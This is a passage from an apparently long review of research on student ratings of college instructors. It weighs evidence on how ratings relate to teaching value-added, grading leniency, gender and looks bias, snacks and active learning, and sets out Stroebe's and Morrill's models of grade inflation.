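Warnick and colleagues tested whether value-added estimated from one set of students predicted the results of others. Suppose it predicts that one instructor's students will finish 0.1 points ahead of another's. If they finish 0.1 points ahead, the coefficient is 1. If they finish only 0.03 ahead, it is 0.3, and much of the apparent difference came from who enrolled or from chance. One test used estimates from before the new policy to predict the results of randomly assigned students. Another checked whether students' results changed as predicted when instructors changed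 courses or went on leave.

| Test at Purdue (1 is perfect) | Earlier grades and test scores only | Course histories | Random assignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predicting randomly assigned students' results | 0.33 | 0.72 | – |
| Changes in who teaches, 2018–2023 | 0.28 | 0.71 | 0.79 |
| Changes in who teaches, 2011–2023 | 0.25 | 0.91 | – |

The usual controls failed badly. Controlling for course histories worked nearly as well as random assignment, and the two methods ranked instructors within a subject similarly, with a correlation of .83. The coefficients for course histories were below 1, which suggests that some bias may remain, but the coefficients for random assignment were also below 1.

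### From Texas classrooms to earnings

Warnick and colleagues then applied the method to 33 public universities in Texas, which enroll nearly a tenth of all four-year university students in the United States. State records link the transcripts to wages for students who stayed in Texas and were not self-employed. In a test based on changes in who taught each course, controlling for course histories again removed most of the bias at most universities.

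An instructor one standard deviation better than average raised students' GPA in the next semester by 0.13 points, about as much as turning one B into an A. An instructor one standard deviation better at raising earnings increased students' earnings by 17 percent six years after they entered college.

The earnings figure is hard to believe if it means that each instructor adds that much separately. A bachelor's degree takes about 40 courses, and if the instructors' effects were independent and additive, they would produce a standard deviation in log earnings of 0.17 × √40, or about 1.1. The actual standard deviation is 0.64 among students in education courses and 0.75 in engineering. Either the effects overlap, as when several instructors each help keep a student in engineering, or the estimates are too large. The grade estimates look more plausible.

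An instructor's rank, race, gender, age and salary together explained only 1.6 percent of the variation in value-added to grades and 0.9 percent of the variation in value-added to earnings. A committee that used these characteristics instead of ratings would be no better at identifying the instructors who add the most to students' grades or earnings.

### Ratings at Texas Tech

Warnick and colleagues collected student ratings from 2006 to 2023 for one of the Texas universities, Texas Tech, and averaged them for each of about 3,000 instructors. They grouped the rating questions into general impressions of the instructor, how well the instructor taught the material, and the course as a whole. They measured leniency as the difference between an instructor's average grades and those of others teaching the same subject at the same level.

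The table gives the results from the May 2025 version of their paper. Each number is the difference, in standard deviations, associated with a rating one standard deviation higher, and can be read roughly as a correlation.

| Type of question | Value-added to grades | Value-added to earnings | Leniency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instructor | 0.08 | 0.00 | 0.16 |
| Teaching | 0.10 | −0.01 | 0.16 |
| Course | 0.09 | −0.02 | 0.17 |

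Students of highly rated instructors got only very slightly better grades the next semester. Instructors whose teaching scores were one standard deviation higher raised students' next-semester GPA by about 0.013 points more. The higher-rated of two instructors would be the better one about 53 percent of the time.

Ratings had no detectable relationship with instructors' value-added to students' earnings, and the sample was large enough to rule out a correlation much above .05. However, errors in the earnings estimates could hide a weak relationship, as noise in exam scores can.

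In the paper's May 2025 version, ratings were 1.5 to 2 times as strongly related to leniency as to instructors' value-added to grades. *Degrading the Grade* (Morrill, 2026) cites an April 2026 revision for a ratio of about three. Both versions support the view that ratings reflect grading more than teaching, but the May 2025 evidence is weaker than its ratio suggests. Its margins of error for leniency are about 0.1, so chance could explain much of the difference between the two relationships.

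The leniency measure in that version also doesn't account for students' backgrounds, so an instructor who has able students or teaches well could look lenient. Noise in the value-added estimates also weakens their correlation with ratings. These correlations therefore support the claim that ratings are a poor guide to value-added more strongly than the claim that students reward leniency.

### Who gets another contract

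Texas Tech appears to use the ratings anyway. Warnick and colleagues checked whether instructors outside the tenure system, whose contracts are easier to end, taught the same subject there the following year. Roughly 80 percent did, and those with ratings one standard deviation higher were 4 percentage points more likely to return. Neither kind of value-added significantly predicted who returned.

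Instructors in the lowest 5 percent for ratings were much less likely to return than those rated just above them, and nearly 30 percent less likely than those in the top 5 percent. More than half still came back. The data record who returned but not who made the decision, so some may have left by choice after a bad year. Department heads may also have known of problems that students noticed too. But a sudden drop at the bottom is what one would expect if department heads used very low ratings as a reason not to renew contracts.

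Warnick and colleagues estimate that if the university kept the same pattern of renewals but based them on instructors' value-added to earnings, its students' later earnings would rise by 2.7 percent on average. The university could not run such a policy, because it would have to wait up to six years to see the earnings. The estimate depends on the earnings effects being as large as they seem.

### Why the results differ

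The Air Force Academy study measured later performance in courses that build on calculus, while the Texas study used students' grades in all their courses the next semester. As Warnick and colleagues acknowledge, those grades depend partly on how generously the students' next subjects are graded. A popular instructor who steers students toward generously graded subjects would therefore have positive value-added to grades even if students learned nothing extra.

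Instructors also vary more in some places than in others. When all instructors teach the same syllabus and have seen the exam, as at the Air Force Academy, coaching for the exam is one of the few ways to stand out, and its benefits may not last. At Phoenix, instructors differed much more, and those who raised grades in the first course also tended to raise them in the second. If ratings depend on how well students do in the current course, they will weakly predict later success at schools like Phoenix and may predict worse later results at schools like the Academy.

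If strong students seek out highly rated instructors, that can also create a positive link between ratings and later performance. Controlling for students' course histories removes most of this bias, but what remains could account for a correlation as small as .08 or .10. The clearest negative results come from the Air Force Academy and Bocconi, where students could not choose their instructors.

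Of these places, Texas Tech is most like the universities where committees usually use ratings, because its students choose their classes and its instructors set their own grades. Studies at the military academies measure instructors' effects on students more cleanly, but under unusual conditions.

### Does lenient grading harm students?

If ratings reward lenient grading, it matters whether lenient grading harms students. Economic theory gives no clear answer, because a strict standard makes some students work harder but discourages others, who may give up. Morrill cites a 2010 study by Babcock, which compared classes in the same course with the same instructor and found that students studied about half as much when the class expected an A as when it expected a C. But some students may need a generous grade to stay in school.

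In *Easy A's, Less Pay* (2026), Denning, Nesbit and colleagues separated these effects using records from high schools in Los Angeles and Maryland. They predicted each student's grade in math and English from current and past test scores, earlier grades, attendance and other information. A teacher who regularly gave higher grades than predicted had high "mean grade inflation". They also predicted whether each student would pass, to find teachers who gave a D or better to students whom other teachers would have failed.

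Denning and colleagues found that students did worse later when their teachers inflated grades more. When teachers' average grades were one standard deviation more inflated, students' test scores the next year were about 0.02 standard deviations lower. Students were also 0.8 percentage points less likely to graduate from high school in Los Angeles and 0.1 points less likely in Maryland. In Maryland, where the records continue into adulthood, they were less likely to go to college and earned less up to six years after they were due to finish high school. Denning and colleagues point out that if teachers had given higher grades because students learned something that tests miss, such as how to work in groups, those students should have done better later.

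Denning and colleagues estimate that each year of teaching by such a teacher reduces students' combined lifetime earnings by $213,872 in present value. For 100 students, that would be about $2,100 each. They projected whole careers from a few early years of earnings, so the direction of the effect is more certain than its size.

Making it easier to pass had better results. Students of teachers one standard deviation more lenient about passing were 1.2 percentage points less likely to repeat a grade in Los Angeles and 0.4 points less likely in Maryland, and were 0.2 to 0.5 points more likely to graduate. Their later test scores were no lower. The benefits went mainly to students who had been doing badly. More students entered two-year college programs, but fewer started or completed bachelor's degrees.

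Teachers who were lenient in one way were often lenient in the other. The two measures of leniency had a correlation of .86 in Los Angeles, so the estimates of their separate effects there depend on the few teachers who were lenient in only one way. In Maryland the correlation was .35, but 97 to 98 percent of students passed, so teachers had little room to be lenient about passing.

According to Morrill, *Variability in the Grades Teachers Give* (McKenzie and Allensworth, 2025) reached a more favorable conclusion, finding that among equally effective teachers, more lenient grading slightly improved students' later outcomes. But lenient teachers may also be weak ones. In Los Angeles, teachers with more inflated averages tended to raise test scores less (a correlation of −.41). A study that does not separate leniency from weak teaching will attribute some of the harm of weak teaching to grades.

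The studies may also cover different kinds of students. A single measure of leniency combines generosity that helps failing students pass with generosity that lets good students stop working. The net effect could be positive in schools where many students are close to failing and negative elsewhere.

Higher grades can also help individual students without helping a whole class. Denning and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Landaud and others in which students who got higher GPAs by chance did better in the long run. Colleges and employers reward a better transcript, whatever the student learned. If an instructor raises everyone's grades, students still get better transcripts, but they have less reason to study, and employers may eventually discount the grades.

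Most college instructors teach few students at risk of failing, so their situation is probably closer to that of teachers who inflate averages. The Naval Academy results fit this, since easy graders' students did worse in the next course. So do the results of *Tenure system and its impact on grading leniency* (Keng, 2018), which studies a public university in Taiwan that introduced a tenure system for some assistant professors. Those under the new system were 15 percent less likely to fail students, and their value-added to grades in later courses fell by 0.32 standard deviations. But professors trying to earn tenure may also have spent less time on teaching, which could have hurt students regardless of grading.

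## What else besides grades moves ratings?

Instructors control some of the other things that affect ratings, such as how entertaining the lectures are, how much work the course takes and whether there are cookies in the room. They can't do much about their gender or looks, and few can switch from statistics to literature to get better ratings. Instructors can manipulate only the factors they control, but the others can still make ratings unfair, for example if students rate women lower than equally good men.

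### The Dr. Fox lecture

Naftulin, Ware and Donnelly (1973) gave the best-known demonstration that a performance can win good ratings. They gave an actor an impressive fictitious biography, named him Dr. Fox and had him lecture on "Mathematical Game Theory as Applied to Physician Education". Armstrong (1980) describes the talk as double talk, false logic, contradictory statements and irrelevant humor. The actor gave it three times, to a total of 55 psychiatrists, psychologists, social workers, educators and administrators. They found it clear and stimulating, and none realized it was nonsense.

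The study did not include a comparison lecture with real content or test what the audience had learned. The listeners knew little about game theory and had been told that the speaker was distinguished. Students who spend a term with an instructor have many more chances to notice if the lectures make no sense.

Ware and Williams followed up in 1975 with a better design. They showed 207 students lectures that differed in how much material they covered and in how "seductive", or expressive, the delivery was. The students then rated the lecture and took a 26-item test. Those who saw the expressive lectures gave higher ratings and also scored higher on the test, so the higher ratings partly reflected something useful. But students gave higher ratings to lectures that covered more material only when the delivery was dull. Expressive lectures got about the same ratings whether they covered a lot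 or a little, so a dean could not have used these ratings to tell which of two lively lecturers had taught more.

Peer and Babad (2014), in *The Doctor Fox research (1973) rerevisited*, showed the original Dr. Fox video to several new samples of students. They tested whether it was rated well because viewers tended to agree with the statements on the form, were unfamiliar with the topic, or deferred to a supposed world authority. Every sample rated the lecture well. But when asked about their learning, the students said they had enjoyed the lecture and did not think they had learned from it. This undercuts the original claim that a charming speaker can make people believe they have learned. Rating forms are still a concern, because they often ask whether the lecturer was clear and stimulating, and Dr. Fox did well on those questions.

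Likeability, which overlaps with showmanship, also predicts ratings. Stroebe describes a German study by Feistauer and Richter in which 260 students rated 26 psychology instructors. How much students liked an instructor in the first ten minutes of the first session accounted for 9.4 percent of the variation in overall ratings near the end of term in lectures and 20.5 percent in seminars. Liking at the end of term accounted for 36.5 percent in lectures and 54.7 percent in seminars, but these figures are hard to interpret because students may come to like an instructor who teaches well. The first-session figures are more troubling because an instructor can't teach much in ten minutes.

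### Chocolate, cookies and workload

In *Fudging the Numbers*, Youmans and Jee (2007) had an independent experimenter, rather than the instructor, collect course evaluations from six discussion sections and offer chocolate to three of them first. Those three sections gave higher ratings. With only three sections in each group, ordinary differences between sections could have produced some of the gap.

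Manuel Wenk told Tes that a colleague gave the same talk in summer and winter and got much better evaluations in winter, when he brought chocolate (*Giving out biscuits improves teacher ratings*). *Availability of cookies during an academic course session affects evaluation of teaching* (Hessler, Pöpping and colleagues, 2018), a German trial that Wenk worked on, tested the idea more carefully. It randomly divided 118 medical students into 20 groups for a session on emergency medicine. Ten groups had 500 grams of chocolate cookies in the room. All the groups had the same teachers, content and materials.

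Among the 112 students who completed the 38-question form, the cookie groups gave their teachers an average total of 113.4 points and the other groups gave 109.2, a difference of 0.68 standard deviations. The cookie groups also rated the course material 0.66 standard deviations higher, although it was identical. This resembles the halo effect on ratings of handwriting and classroom facilities at the University of Washington.

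The effect size of 0.68 makes the difference sound larger than it is. The gap in total scores was under 4 percent, which was large relative to the spread because most students gave high scores. Students in the same group also share a mood, so the trial is closer to a comparison of 20 groups than of 112 independent people. The teachers could see who had cookies and may have been more cheerful themselves. The students also rated a single session soon after it ended. Cookies may have less effect on ratings that students fill in at home about a whole term, though an instructor who hands them out on evaluation day matches the conditions of the chocolate study quite closely.

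The evidence on workload is more mixed. Marsh and Centra found that, on official forms, students give somewhat higher ratings to courses with more work, up to a point, as long as they find the work useful. Stroebe argues that students reward easy courses, citing large studies of RateMyProfessors. But "easiness" on that site can refer to light work or generous grades, so those studies cannot separate workload from leniency. Cutting pointless assignments to improve ratings would do no harm. The incentive would do harm if it led instructors to cut useful ones, but the data from official forms suggest that this would seldom raise ratings.

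### Two instructors, two names

In the most widely cited experiment on gender, which Boring and colleagues reanalyzed, a male and a female teaching assistant swapped names for some of their online students. *What's in a Name* (MacNell, Driscoll and Hunt, 2014) reports the original study, which took place in a five-week summer course in North Carolina. The assistants got higher scores under the male name on all 12 questions analyzed. On an index that combined the questions, the gap was significant only at the .10 level, a looser standard than the usual .05. The researchers defended that standard partly because their sample was small.

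MacNell, Driscoll and Hunt (2015) wrote that a single case study could not establish a broad pattern, and NC State (2014) reported that they considered the study a pilot. They still concluded that relying on student ratings "systematically disadvantages women".

In *Small samples, unreasonable generalizations, and outliers*, Uttl and Violo (2021) reexamined the data and found that three students had given the lowest possible score on all or nearly all questions. All three were in groups that believed their assistant was a woman. The table shows how many points higher, on a 5-point scale, students rated an assistant they believed was a man, with and without those three students.

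| Question | All 43 students | Without the three |
|---|---|---|
| Promptness | 0.80 | 0.35 |
| Fairness | 0.76 | 0.50 |
| Praise | 0.67 | 0.34 |
| Professionalism | 0.61 | 0.08 |
| Enthusiasm | 0.57 | 0.11 |
| Feedback | 0.47 | −0.01 |
| Responsiveness | 0.22 | −0.13 |

Without the three students, none of the gaps between the supposed man and the supposed woman was significant, and the real woman scored higher than the real man on every question. Uttl and Violo conclude that the bias disappears. They also point out that a small group's average is weak evidence about an instructor. The woman averaged 4.31 when students thought she was a man. Under her own name, she averaged 3.73 from all eight students and 4.49 without the two unhappy ones.

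Their reanalysis shows that the experiment is too fragile to prove bias, but it doesn't show that bias was absent. Removing the three students assumes that they would have been just as angry with a man. If bias works by making a few students furious rather than making everyone slightly less generous, removing those students removes the effect. If three such students had been randomly distributed among the 43, all three would have landed in the supposed woman's groups about 9 percent of the time, which is suggestive but far from conclusive. Even without the three students, a half-point gap in fairness ratings remained, which a larger sample might have shown to be real.

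Uttl and Violo's complaint that the study had only one male and one female instructor seems weaker, since each taught under both names. Having only two instructors does limit how far the result applies to others.

### Other evidence on gender

Later experiments have also had problems. Mitchell and Martin, in *Gender Bias in Student Evaluations*, report that a man got higher scores than a woman for an identical online course. But the two taught at different colleges, as Stroebe notes, so they had different students. In another online study, by Khazan and colleagues, students gave the same teaching assistant five times as many negative evaluations when they thought she was a woman. Most of the low scores came from female students. Uttl and Violo (2021), in *Gender bias in student evaluation of teaching or a mirage?*, dispute that finding as well.

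In *Swimming against the Tide*, Graves, Hoshino-Browne and Lui (2017) filmed two men and two women, all professional actors, who had rehearsed giving the same eight-minute physics lecture in the same way. They analyzed ratings from 121 students at two American universities, each of whom watched one version, and found no overall effect of the lecturer's gender. Male students, however, rated the men 3.88 and the women 3.44 on a 5-point scale, and were more willing to recommend hiring the men. Female students rated the women slightly higher, 3.73 to 3.55, but the difference was not significant.

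Students of both sexes gave the men higher marks for scientific thinking and hands-on skills, even though all four videos used the same footage of the laser demonstration. The actors may have differed in ways rehearsal could not remove. Male students gave one of the men an average of 4.20, and his popularity could account for part of the gap.

A result of "no overall effect" can therefore mislead. If students rated as those in Graves and colleagues' study did, a class that was three quarters male, as many physics classes are, would give a male instructor about 3.80 and a female instructor about 3.51.

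The best large study is *Gender Bias in Teaching Evaluations*, by Mengel, Sauermann and Zölitz (2019). They used nearly 20,000 evaluations from the business and economics school at Maastricht University in the Netherlands, which assigned students to instructors at random. Women got systematically lower ratings, mainly from male students, and junior women fared worst. The instructor's gender made no difference to students' grades or study hours, so nothing in the data suggests that the women taught less effectively. Stroebe notes that the gap was especially large in courses with mathematical content.

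Other studies have found no evidence of bias against women, including a double-blind field experiment with economics students by Andersson and colleagues (2023) and two experiments in Denmark by Binderkrantz and colleagues (2022). Cipriani used data from an Italian university and concluded that there was too little evidence to blame ratings for the shortage of women in economics. Some studies of RateMyProfessors have found a slight disadvantage for women, and others have found none.

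Ayllón, Lefgren and colleagues (2025), in *'Sorting' Out Gender Discrimination and Disadvantage*, think results differ partly because the studies measure different things. Experiments with swapped names test whether students rate the same behavior differently when a woman does it. Studies with random assignment, like the one at Maastricht, test whether students rate equally effective men and women differently. If women tend to teach in a somewhat different but equally effective style that some students like less, the random-assignment studies will find bias and the name-swapping experiments won't. This can't be the whole explanation, because name-swapping experiments also differ in their results.

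### Who is in the room

The second reason Ayllón and colleagues give is that students differ and choose their courses. They analyzed 263,460 ratings that 15,862 students gave 2,902 instructors at the University of Girona in Spain between 2015 and 2022. Since each student rated many instructors and each instructor had many students, the researchers could estimate how generous each student was compared with others rating the same instructors. They did this separately for ratings of men and women, and treated the difference as the student's gender bias.

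Students varied a great deal in generosity. A student one standard deviation more generous than average would rate the same professor about 0.34 standard deviations higher. Bias varied less, with a standard deviation of 0.21. Female students rated female professors 0.087 standard deviations higher than male students did, but the two groups were about equally generous to male professors.

Female instructors at Girona received slightly higher ratings than men on average. After Ayllón and colleagues controlled for the instructors' age and status, the field and course, the students and their final grades, women's ratings were 0.046 standard deviations lower than men's. This gap did not appear in the raw averages because female students chose fields and courses with more female instructors. Women taught 48 percent of the classes that female students took and 34 percent of those that male students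 took. In a separate survey of 359 American undergraduates, students who scored one standard deviation higher on a measure of sexist attitudes had taken a smaller share of their recent courses from women, by about 4 percentage points, even within the same major.

A small average gap can therefore hide large differences between individual women. Ayllón and colleagues used earlier ratings to predict how generously each student would rate women. Among women whose students they expected to be in the least generous quarter, 29.4 percent received ratings in the bottom quarter, compared with 17.3 percent of those whose students they expected to be the most generous.

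The predictions of a student's generosity were accurate, but the predictions of bias were much weaker, and the later differences were only about half as large as predicted. The method also can't measure the average level of bias without assuming that men and women teach equally well, because nobody observed the teaching. The finding on generosity is therefore firmer, and generosity affects men's ratings too. Instructors may also be able to exploit it to some extent, since those with a say in the timetable could ask for courses whose students tend to rate generously.

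### Looks, race and subject

RateMyProfessors used to let students mark a professor as "hot", and studies of the site found that professors marked this way tended to get higher ratings. Stroebe cites a study by Felton and colleagues of 6,851 professors in which hotness and rated teaching quality had a correlation of .64. Two smaller studies found correlations of .37 and .16. But the same students gave both scores, and students who like a professor's teaching may be more inclined to call the professor attractive.

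Hamermesh and Parker (2005) had people other than the students who gave the ratings judge the looks of 94 instructors from photographs, then compared these judgments with the instructors' official ratings. The best-looking instructor could expect ratings nearly two standard deviations above the worst-looking. The best-looking and worst-looking of 94 people are usually about five standard deviations apart in looks, so an instructor one standard deviation better-looking than average would gain roughly 0.4 standard deviations in ratings. In Germany, Wolbring and Riordan (2016) found a weaker link among 125 instructors. They then ran an experiment in which students saw a photograph of a more or less attractive person and heard a lecture supposedly by that person. Which photograph the students saw affected how they rated the lecture.

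An instructor's looks may also affect learning somewhat. Wolbring and Riordan found that students missed slightly fewer classes with attractive instructors, and students who attend more probably learn more. The higher ratings would then be a slightly more accurate measure of learning, but they would be no fairer to less attractive instructors.

Most studies of race that Stroebe reviews find lower ratings for instructors who are not white. One covered 280 graduate classes taught by 22 instructors, and another covered 5,630 liberal arts faculty on RateMyProfessors, where the difference came mainly from lower scores for Black faculty. Hamermesh and Parker found lower ratings for minority instructors and for those whose first language was not English. These studies compare ratings from real courses, so they can't rule out differences in courses or teaching as well as an experiment could. Stroebe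 considers prejudice the most likely explanation, since there is no good reason to think minority instructors teach worse.

Ratings differ substantially between subjects. In Centra's data on 238,471 classes, ratings in natural science, mathematics, engineering and computer science were 0.30 standard deviations below those in the humanities. At New York University, Uttl and Smibert (2017) found an average of 4.29 for English classes and 3.68 for mathematics. If class averages have a standard deviation of 0.4, an average mathematics class would be at about the 6th percentile among English classes. A university that held both departments to the same rating standard would deny tenure, promotion or merit pay to far more mathematicians than English teachers. At Girona, ratings in the lowest-rated fields, such as architecture and economics, were about half a standard deviation below those in the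 highest, such as medicine and philosophy.

Some of this gap could reflect worse teaching in quantitative departments, and no study of ratings alone can rule that out. Differences in students' interest could also explain some of it, but the evidence is mixed. Griffin found that initial interest correlated .37 with ratings of the teacher and .50 with ratings of the course. Olivares (2001) measured interest during the first class and found no relation to course ratings, though students whose interest grew during the term rated their instructors higher. Statistics instructors can earn higher ratings by raising students' interest, but their students start out less interested than those in social psychology.

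### Learning more and feeling it less

Students can also misjudge teaching when they have no prejudice or grudge and haven't been given treats. To rate an instructor accurately, they have to judge their own learning, which is hard.

Deslauriers, McCarty and colleagues (2019), in *Measuring actual learning versus feeling of learning in response to being actively engaged in the classroom*, tested this in introductory physics at Harvard. Late in the term, they randomly split 149 students into two groups for two classes on different topics. In the first class, one group heard a polished lecture in which an experienced instructor worked through the problems. The other group tried the same problems in small teams, with the instructor helping and then explaining the solution. The groups swapped methods for the second class. Both groups got the same handouts, and the instructors did not try to persuade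 students that either method was better. After each class, students took a 12-question test and rated how strongly they agreed with statements about the class, such as that they had learned a great deal.

Students scored 0.46 standard deviations higher on the test after the active class than after the lecture, but rated their own learning 0.56 standard deviations lower. If scores follow a bell curve, the typical student in the active class would be at about the 68th percentile of the lecture class on the test and about the 29th on feeling of learning. Students also enjoyed the active class less and thought its instructor was less effective, and end-of-term forms include similar questions.

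Deslauriers and colleagues suggest that a smooth lecture makes the material seem easy, and students mistake the lecturer's fluency for their own understanding. Beginners don't know enough to notice what they have missed. Students who struggle with a problem in class notice their confusion and take it as a sign that the class is going badly, even though the struggle is helping them learn. In an earlier experiment by Shana Carpenter and colleagues, students watched a speaker who either stood upright, kept eye contact and spoke fluidly without notes, or slumped, looked away and read haltingly. Those who saw the fluent speaker thought they had learned more, but they had not.

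This is compatible with Peer and Babad, whose students knew that Dr. Fox had taught them nothing, because it is easier to notice that a lecture is empty than to judge which of two competent classes taught more. Universities mostly use ratings for the harder comparison. The Air Force Academy results are a closer parallel, since professors whose calculus students reported learning more had students who did worse in follow-on courses.

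The Harvard result comes from two meetings of one course at a very selective university, with a test immediately afterward. The students had spent most of the term in a different format, so some of their discomfort may have come from the change itself. A whole term of active classes could give a different result, because students would see from their exam results that the method was working. When Deslauriers and colleagues explained the gap between how much students feel they learn and how much they actually learn near the start of a later course, most students said by the end that they had a more favorable view of active learning.

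An instructor who switches from lectures to active classes may therefore get lower ratings despite teaching better, at least until students get used to the change. Going back to lectures would be an easy way to raise the ratings, and an instructor who did so could sincerely believe that the students knew best.

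## Do instructors grade more easily to get better ratings?

Many instructors believe that strict grading hurts their ratings, and some say that ratings have led them to make their courses easier. At some universities, instructors with insecure jobs give higher grades than their tenured colleagues. But grades have risen for many reasons, and the evidence does not show how much of the rise is due to ratings.

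### Stroebe's process model

Stroebe published a model of how ratings raise grades in 2016 and revised it in 2020. In the model, many students want good grades without too much work, so they give better ratings to instructors who grade easily and sign up for courses known for high grades. Instructors need good ratings to get tenure and raises, so they relax their standards. Grades then rise, and students learn less.

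The evidence is stronger for some of these steps than for others. Evidence from experiments and grade caps supports the claim that students rate easy graders higher, although the effect is modest. Stroebe also cites a study by Olivares of 149 students in seven sections taught by one instructor. Students who considered the instructor a more lenient grader gave higher ratings (a correlation of about .45). A halo effect could explain this, as it could in Griffin's study.

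The evidence that students seek out easy courses is better. In 1991, Sabot and Wakeman-Linn reported that male students at Williams College who were not planning to major in economics were 18 percent less likely to take a second economics course if they got a B instead of an A in the first. This is a weak test of whether students seek easy grades, because a student with a B may decide that he isn't good at economics. At Duke University, Johnson recorded which past course grades students had looked up before choosing. When one of two courses had an average grade of A-minus and the other a B, the odds were 2 to 1 that a student would choose the A-minus course.

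Cornell University began posting every course's median grade online in 1998. Bar, Kadiyali and Zussman compared the years before and after. The share of students in courses with a median of A rose 42 percent, from 23.5 to 33.4 percent, while the share of courses with that median rose only 16 percent. Visits to the website nearly doubled at enrollment time, which suggests students were using it to choose courses. Students with the highest SAT scores were less drawn to the easy courses.

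Students' choice of courses can raise a university's average grade even if no instructor changes how they grade. According to Morrill, about 45 percent of the later rise in Cornell's grades came from students moving into leniently graded courses.

### What instructors say they do

Instructors have reason to care about their ratings, since nearly all colleges use them and Texas Tech seems to drop some instructors with very low ratings. Some of the evidence that instructors lower their standards in response comes from three surveys that Stroebe describes.

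Birnbaum surveyed the faculty of California State University, Fullerton, in 2000 and got 208 replies. About 65 percent of respondents thought that raising their grading standards would lower their ratings, and about as many thought adding content would too. Nearly half said they covered less material than they used to, but they may have had reasons other than ratings for cutting it.

Ryan, Anderson and Birchler directly asked faculty at the University of Wisconsin–La Crosse how student ratings had changed their teaching, four years after the university introduced them. Of the 300 faculty members, 63 percent answered. Of those, 38 percent said the ratings had led them to make their courses less difficult, and 22 percent said they covered less material. Some changes were for the better, as 40 percent said they now did more to identify their course objectives. The survey is from 1980 and relied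 on what instructors remembered changing. It did not measure the grades they gave.

Simpson and Siguaw asked marketing professors how their colleagues tried to influence ratings. Lenient grading was the most common answer, and many also mentioned snacks. Only 52 people replied, or 9 percent of those asked, and they were describing other people's behavior.

These surveys are fairly good evidence of what instructors believe. Stroebe argues that this belief is enough to raise grades, since an instructor who expects students to punish strict grading will grade more easily, whether or not students would actually do so. Studies that find only a weak link between grades and ratings therefore don't refute his argument. Generous grading also has almost no downside for an instructor, so even a small expected gain in ratings could be reason enough to do it.

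Stroebe adds that instructors can lower their standards without meaning to. An instructor with poor ratings might respond to complaints by spending more time on hard topics and dropping a few others. If ratings improve, the instructor keeps the changes, and the course is now easier. Surveys would miss many cases like this.

### When grades rose

The history of American grades only partly supports the model. Stroebe relies on Rojstaczer's data, in which grades rose slowly from the 1930s, jumped in the 1960s, leveled off in the 1970s, and rose again from the 1980s by 0.10 to 0.15 points a decade. Stroebe notes that ratings also became a major source of information about faculty in the 1980s.

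The biggest jump in grades came in the 1960s, when colleges mostly let instructors decide whether to use evaluation forms. A common explanation is that professors wanted to keep weak students from being drafted for the Vietnam War. Ratings then spread fastest between 1973 and 1983, but grades were flat for much of that time. Instructors may have taken some years to adjust their grading, but the timing alone isn't evidence that ratings caused the rise.

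Grades also rose much less in physics, chemistry and mathematics than in the humanities, even though instructors in quantitative subjects get lower ratings and so should be at least as tempted to grade easily. Stroebe says the reason for the gap is unclear, but suggests that scientists agree more on what a course has to cover, which leaves them less room to make it easier.

### Morrill's model of one instructor's choice

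In Stroebe's model, ratings push all instructors toward leniency. Morrill, an economist, wanted to explain why some instructors grade unusually strictly and others unusually leniently, even though they teach the same course to similar students and all know the right standard.

In his model, each instructor chooses *g*, the share of the class that gets an A. Morrill sets the right share at one half to keep the algebra simple. The instructor's payoff is

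*U* = −(μ/2)(*g* − ½)² + *bg* − θ*g*(1 − *g*)

The term with μ represents conscientiousness. The further instructors depart from the right standard, the more it bothers them. The term with θ represents the effort of grading, which is greatest when half the class gets A's, because grading requires fewer hard judgments when nearly everyone passes or nearly everyone fails.

The remaining term, *b*, is the instructor's private incentive to grade leniently. It equals α − δγ, where α is how much the instructor values better ratings, δ is how many more students enroll when grading gets easier, and γ is how much the instructor minds each extra student. γ is negative for an instructor who needs more students to keep a course from being cancelled.

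The instructor does best where the slope of *U* is zero, which gives *b* − (μ − 2θ)(*g* − ½) = 0. Morrill calls μ − 2θ the instructor's net restraint and writes it as λ. Solving for *g* gives

*g* = ½ + *b*/λ

With λ = 1, an instructor with a pull of 0.2 gives A's to 70 percent of the class, and one with a pull of 0.4 gives them to 90 percent. A professor who cares little about ratings and wants a smaller class might have a pull of −0.2 and give A's to 30 percent. Weaker restraint has the same effect as a stronger pull. If λ falls to 0.5, the instructor with a pull of 0.2 also gives A's to 90 percent.

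A department can meet a target of 50 percent A's even if half its instructors give 70 percent and the other half give 30 percent, so a dean who looked only at the average would see no problem. At Morrill's university, 16.7 percent of students in one section of Principles of Microeconomics got A's in spring 2025, compared with 80.5 percent in another. That fall, 41 of the 42 students in one section got an A.

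### Penalties and publicity

Morrill uses the model to compare two ways a university could use its grade records. In one, the department chair penalizes instructors in proportion to the square of their distance from the department's average. Each instructor then chooses a weighted average of the share they would prefer, *ĝ*, and the department average, *ḡ*:

*g* = (λ*ĝ* + ρ*ḡ*) / (λ + ρ)

Here ρ is the severity of the penalty. Suppose that half of a large department would like to give 70 percent A's and half would like to give 90 percent, and that λ and ρ are both 1. The two groups settle at 75 and 85 percent. The gap between the groups halves, but the average stays at 80.

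The penalty can make grades more consistent without the chair knowing the right standard, but for the same reason it cannot correct a department that is too lenient overall. The average stays the same only under certain conditions, such as instructors having equal restraint. If restraint varies, the average moves toward what the more restrained instructors prefer, because they change their grading less. Morrill also warns that a harsh penalty for small departures could let the whole department settle on any common standard, including A's for everyone.

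If the university instead published the same information to students, they would find the easy sections more quickly, so enrollment would respond more to grading and δ would rise. Suppose two instructors both have an α of 0.2, but one wants more students (γ = −0.1) and the other wants fewer (γ = 0.1). With λ = 1 and δ = 1, they give A's to 80 and 60 percent of their classes. If publication raises δ to 2, they give A's to 90 and 50 percent. The average is still 70 percent, but the gap has doubled from 20 to 40 percentage points. This result assumes that instructors who care a lot about ratings are no more likely than others to want small classes.

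There is some evidence for both predictions, but neither has been properly tested. Occidental College sent instructors reports comparing their grades with their colleagues', with no penalty attached. The strict graders raised their grades relative to the lenient ones, who did not change theirs, so the spread narrowed but the average did not fall. When Cornell published grades, students moved toward easy courses, but Bar and colleagues found no response from the faculty. NC State also publishes its grades, which vary widely, but that does not show that publication caused the variation.

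Morrill describes a related 2026 paper by Gans and Kominers, *What Does a Grade Mean?*, about what employers and others can learn from a transcript. In their model, all instructors have the same motives and so grade the same way. Gans and Kominers show how to use a full transcript to compare students who took courses of different difficulty with different classmates. If transcripts included that comparison, instructors could no longer attract students by grading easily, but they would presumably still have an incentive to grade easily for better ratings.

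Morrill assumes that ratings reward leniency and that instructors care about their ratings, so his model can't show that instructors respond to this incentive in practice. The spread at NC State could also come from honest disagreement about what deserves an A, as he acknowledges, or from differences between students who choose early classes and those who choose late ones. But the model predicts that the most lenient graders should be instructors whose jobs depend on ratings, which researchers can check.

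### Do instructors with insecure jobs grade more easily?

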